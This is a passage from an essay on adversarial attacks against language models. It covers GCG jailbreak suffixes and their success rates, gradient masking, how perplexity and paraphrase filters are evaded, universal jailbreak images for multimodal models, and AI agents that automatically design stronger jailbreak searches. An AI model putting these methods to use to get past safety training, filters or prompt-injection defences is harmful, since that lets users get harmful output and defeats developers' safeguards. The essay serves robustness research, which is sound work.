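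The evidence came the next month, when Zou and colleagues published GCG, which differs from AutoPrompt only in what they call a "seemingly minor change". In September, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) reported that GCG suffixes made Vicuna 7B comply with 79% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a suffix. Guanaco 7B complied with 96%, up from 31%. ARCA's success rate on Vicuna had been at most 8%, though with a different goal. The difference in goals probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and Vicuna had not been weakened to produce it.

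The same suffixes succeeded on only 12% of requests to MPT-Chat and 4% to ChatGLM. The search had used gradients from Vicuna and Guanaco alone, so these figures measure transfer between models and do not show how well ChatGLM would resist suffixes optimised for it. A high figure can also mislead, since Falcon complied with 70% of requests with the suffix but 78% without it.

### When gradients fail but adversarial inputs exist

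Researchers had previously mistaken failed attacks on image models for evidence of robustness. Under gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial inputs still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and the seventh partly.

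One of the six, thermometer encoding, made images discrete on purpose. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Each pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes a row of bits. With ten levels, bit k is

τₖ(x) = 1 if x > k/10, and 0 otherwise.

Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and it turns 0.67 into the same code. The derivative is zero except at the thresholds, as it is for a sampled token. The designers of the encoding tested it with a gradient attack they had devised for discrete codes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the encoded classifier kept 50% accuracy under this attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.031.

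Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding on the forward pass and the derivative of a ramp on the backward pass:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66, the first six entries of the ramp are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the rest are zero. Rounding the entries up gives the true code. (The paper says rounding down, which would give all zeros.) The first six entries rise at the same rate as x, so the attack uses the sum of the loss gradients for the first six bits as the pixel's gradient. Repeated small steps then move the pixel until it crosses a threshold and a bit changes. The attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0%.

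The attack is related to the straight-through estimator. Using the ramp in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) instead attacked the same defence by training substitute models and crafting adversarial images on them.

Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training (training on attacked images) had seemed stronger still, with 80% accuracy against the designers' attack. The ramp reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had learned to resist a weak attack. The designers' own results contained a warning. An attacker with more information should never do worse, but the attack with full access left accuracy at 80%, while images crafted on a different model lowered it to 67%.

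Athalye and colleagues list other such signs, including random search finding adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on the change. ARCA's results on GPT-2 are similar. Sampling had found solutions that ARCA missed, and giving ARCA ten times as many tokens still left most tasks unsolved.

The comparison with thermometer codes is imperfect because a prompt has no continuous quantity behind its tokens. A thermometer code is computed from a real pixel value, which an attacker is allowed to change by small amounts until a bit flips. An attacker working on text can keep an unrounded copy of the embeddings, as PEZ does, but there may be no good tokens near it. A GPT-style model's gradients can still be useful, since the image attack relied on gradients that passed through the same kind of model. The conclusion about robustness requires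 only that they were of little use to ARCA and GBDA on these tasks.

Randomness can mask gradients too. One of the broken defences switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws before each step and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Yadav and colleagues' attack on diffusion language models used only one random sample per step, so it may have failed for the same reason.

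The designers of another random defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence over the full range of random transformations, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

### The argument from cost

That defence's designers misjudged how much computation an attack would need, but attacks on text do take far more than attacks on images. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than typical image attacks. FGSM needs one gradient, while the GCG suffixes in their experiments took 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models. They propose defining an attacker by a computing budget, since the max norm makes little sense for chatbots. They would count a defence as useful if it substantially increased the computation an attack needs.

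Jain and colleagues' best example is a filter that rejects gibberish. It computes a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and rejects anything above the highest value in a set of ordinary harmful requests. It caught practically every GCG prompt. An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss and look for a suffix that is both effective and fluent, but GCG could not do both well. As perplexity gained weight in the loss, the success rate fell to that of harmful requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues would expect a gradient attack on images to quickly both fool the model and pass a comparable filter.

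A stricter version of the filter, which checks the prompt in short windows, also flagged about one harmless prompt in eleven. Attacks with shorter suffixes still succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of all the shorter suffixes passed the windowed filter. If the two outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would both succeed and pass the filter.

A second defence uses another model to paraphrase each prompt, which reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%. But with access to the paraphrasing model's weights, GCG found an input that made that model reproduce an adversarial string exactly. So the protection depended partly on keeping those weights secret.

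Athalye and colleagues reject outright the argument that a model is more robust because attacking it takes more computation. They write that if an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model is no more robust. Jain and colleagues are discussing an increase in computation by a factor of 100,000 or more, which could require more computing power than some attackers have. Both positions are reasonable because the first concerns whether an adversarial input exists and the second concerns how hard it is to find, which may matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to deploy a chatbot.

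An experiment measures how much computation one attack needs, which can only be an upper limit on what the most efficient attack needs. A defender needs a lower limit, and Jain and colleagues list proving one as an open question, along with whether someone will develop much better text optimisers. The computation per misuse may also be low, because an attacker can reuse a suffix that works on many requests. For models with public weights, Jain and colleagues note that an attacker could remove the safety training by fine-tuning and would not need an adversarial prompt.

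Slow attacks can also hinder defenders. Adversarial training on images needs fewer than ten gradient steps for each attack, so a developer can generate new attacks throughout training. A single GCG string can take hours to find. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts written by people, and optimised suffixes succeeded against the resulting models about as often as before.

### Newer attacks through images

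Later research has strengthened the case that continuous inputs are a weak point. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised one image to work with many different requests. The table gives the percentage of replies to harmful requests that an automatic classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | No attack | Text suffix from GCG | Image, one target reply | Image, several target replies |
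|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 1.9% | 26.6% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 2.9% | 23.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 3.4% | 40.1% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 18.5% | 33.2% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

The images were optimised for each model separately, whereas the text suffix was apparently general-purpose, so the comparison probably favours the images. The choice of target also mattered. With a single agreeable phrase as the target, the image did worse than the text suffix on Phi. Drawing the target at random from a set of phrases raised the image's success rate from 20.5% to 93.4%.

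The experiments also show that images are not perfectly continuous. Saving the picture with whole-number pixel values and loading it again could disrupt the attack. Rahmatullaev and colleagues solved this by adding random noise about the size of the rounding error during the search, so that the final image would tolerate rounding. This would not work for tokens, because rounding an embedding to a token moves it much further than rounding moves a pixel.

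### Letting AI agents improve the search

Text attacks have improved too, and part of that improvement is now automated. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks, a fixed limit on computation for each attack and a program that scores results. The agents wrote, tested and revised new search algorithms, mostly without human help.

In some tests, which resemble the known-solution tasks for GPT-2, the search must find 15 tokens that make a model write a random sequence of 10. A solution should exist, since the input can simply ask the model to repeat the sequence. The rate of 16 to 25 bits of input per bit of output is therefore not a general limit for tokens. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the strongest published method reached an average loss of 4.02 on new sequences, or 2.45 after automatic tuning of its settings. The best algorithm from an agent running Claude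 Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, started the search from the target sequence itself and reached 0.04. The researchers excluded this shortcut because it would not help with real attacks, but it shows that the published searches had missed an easy solution.

The new algorithms also did better against models with defences. One was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The best older method, after tuning, made it obey such an instruction in 82% of cases, and the best new ones did so in 100%. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the success rate on 40 held-out requests rose from 47.5% to as much as 80%. The 80% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported whichever of the 100 versions in each run did best on those same requests.

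Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning published ideas, with few new ones. This makes the result more worrying for the second premise, because evaluators already had the same components and a model's apparent robustness still depended on how well someone combined them. *Claudini* argues that developers should, at a minimum, test any new defence against agents of this kind. The same caution applies to Ciosek and colleagues' finding that GCG succeeded on at most 5% of requests to Qwen3 4B. The model may be robust, or the search may suit it badly.

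### Attackers that use no gradients

The algorithms in *Claudini* still need the model's weights, but other attackers do not. *Claudini* reviews a family of methods in which a language model writes a request in ordinary prose, reads the target's reply and tries again, sometimes over several turns of conversation. According to its paper's title, one of these methods, PAIR, can jailbreak a model in twenty queries. A query to a large chatbot is not the same unit as an evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter model, but an argument about computation based on GCG's 513,000 evaluations doesn't apply to such an attacker. A failed gradient search also doesn't show that a model can resist these methods, because rephrasing a request may reach prompts that replacing tokens one at a time would not.

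Optimised text still has practical drawbacks. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, write that defences still detect GCG's incoherent suffixes easily, and that forcing the search to produce coherent text often stops it from working on robust models. This agrees with what Jain and colleagues found three years earlier. Attacks that do stay coherent often change the meaning of the request, so the model answers a different question from the one the attacker intended.

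One attack method uses a diffusion language model to steer the search towards fluent text that keeps the original meaning, and it needs no direct access to the target's gradients. Its developers report that its prompts have low perplexity. If these prompts get past filters in practice, the difficulty of making an attack both fluent and successful was a weakness of GCG's search rather than a lasting protection for language models.
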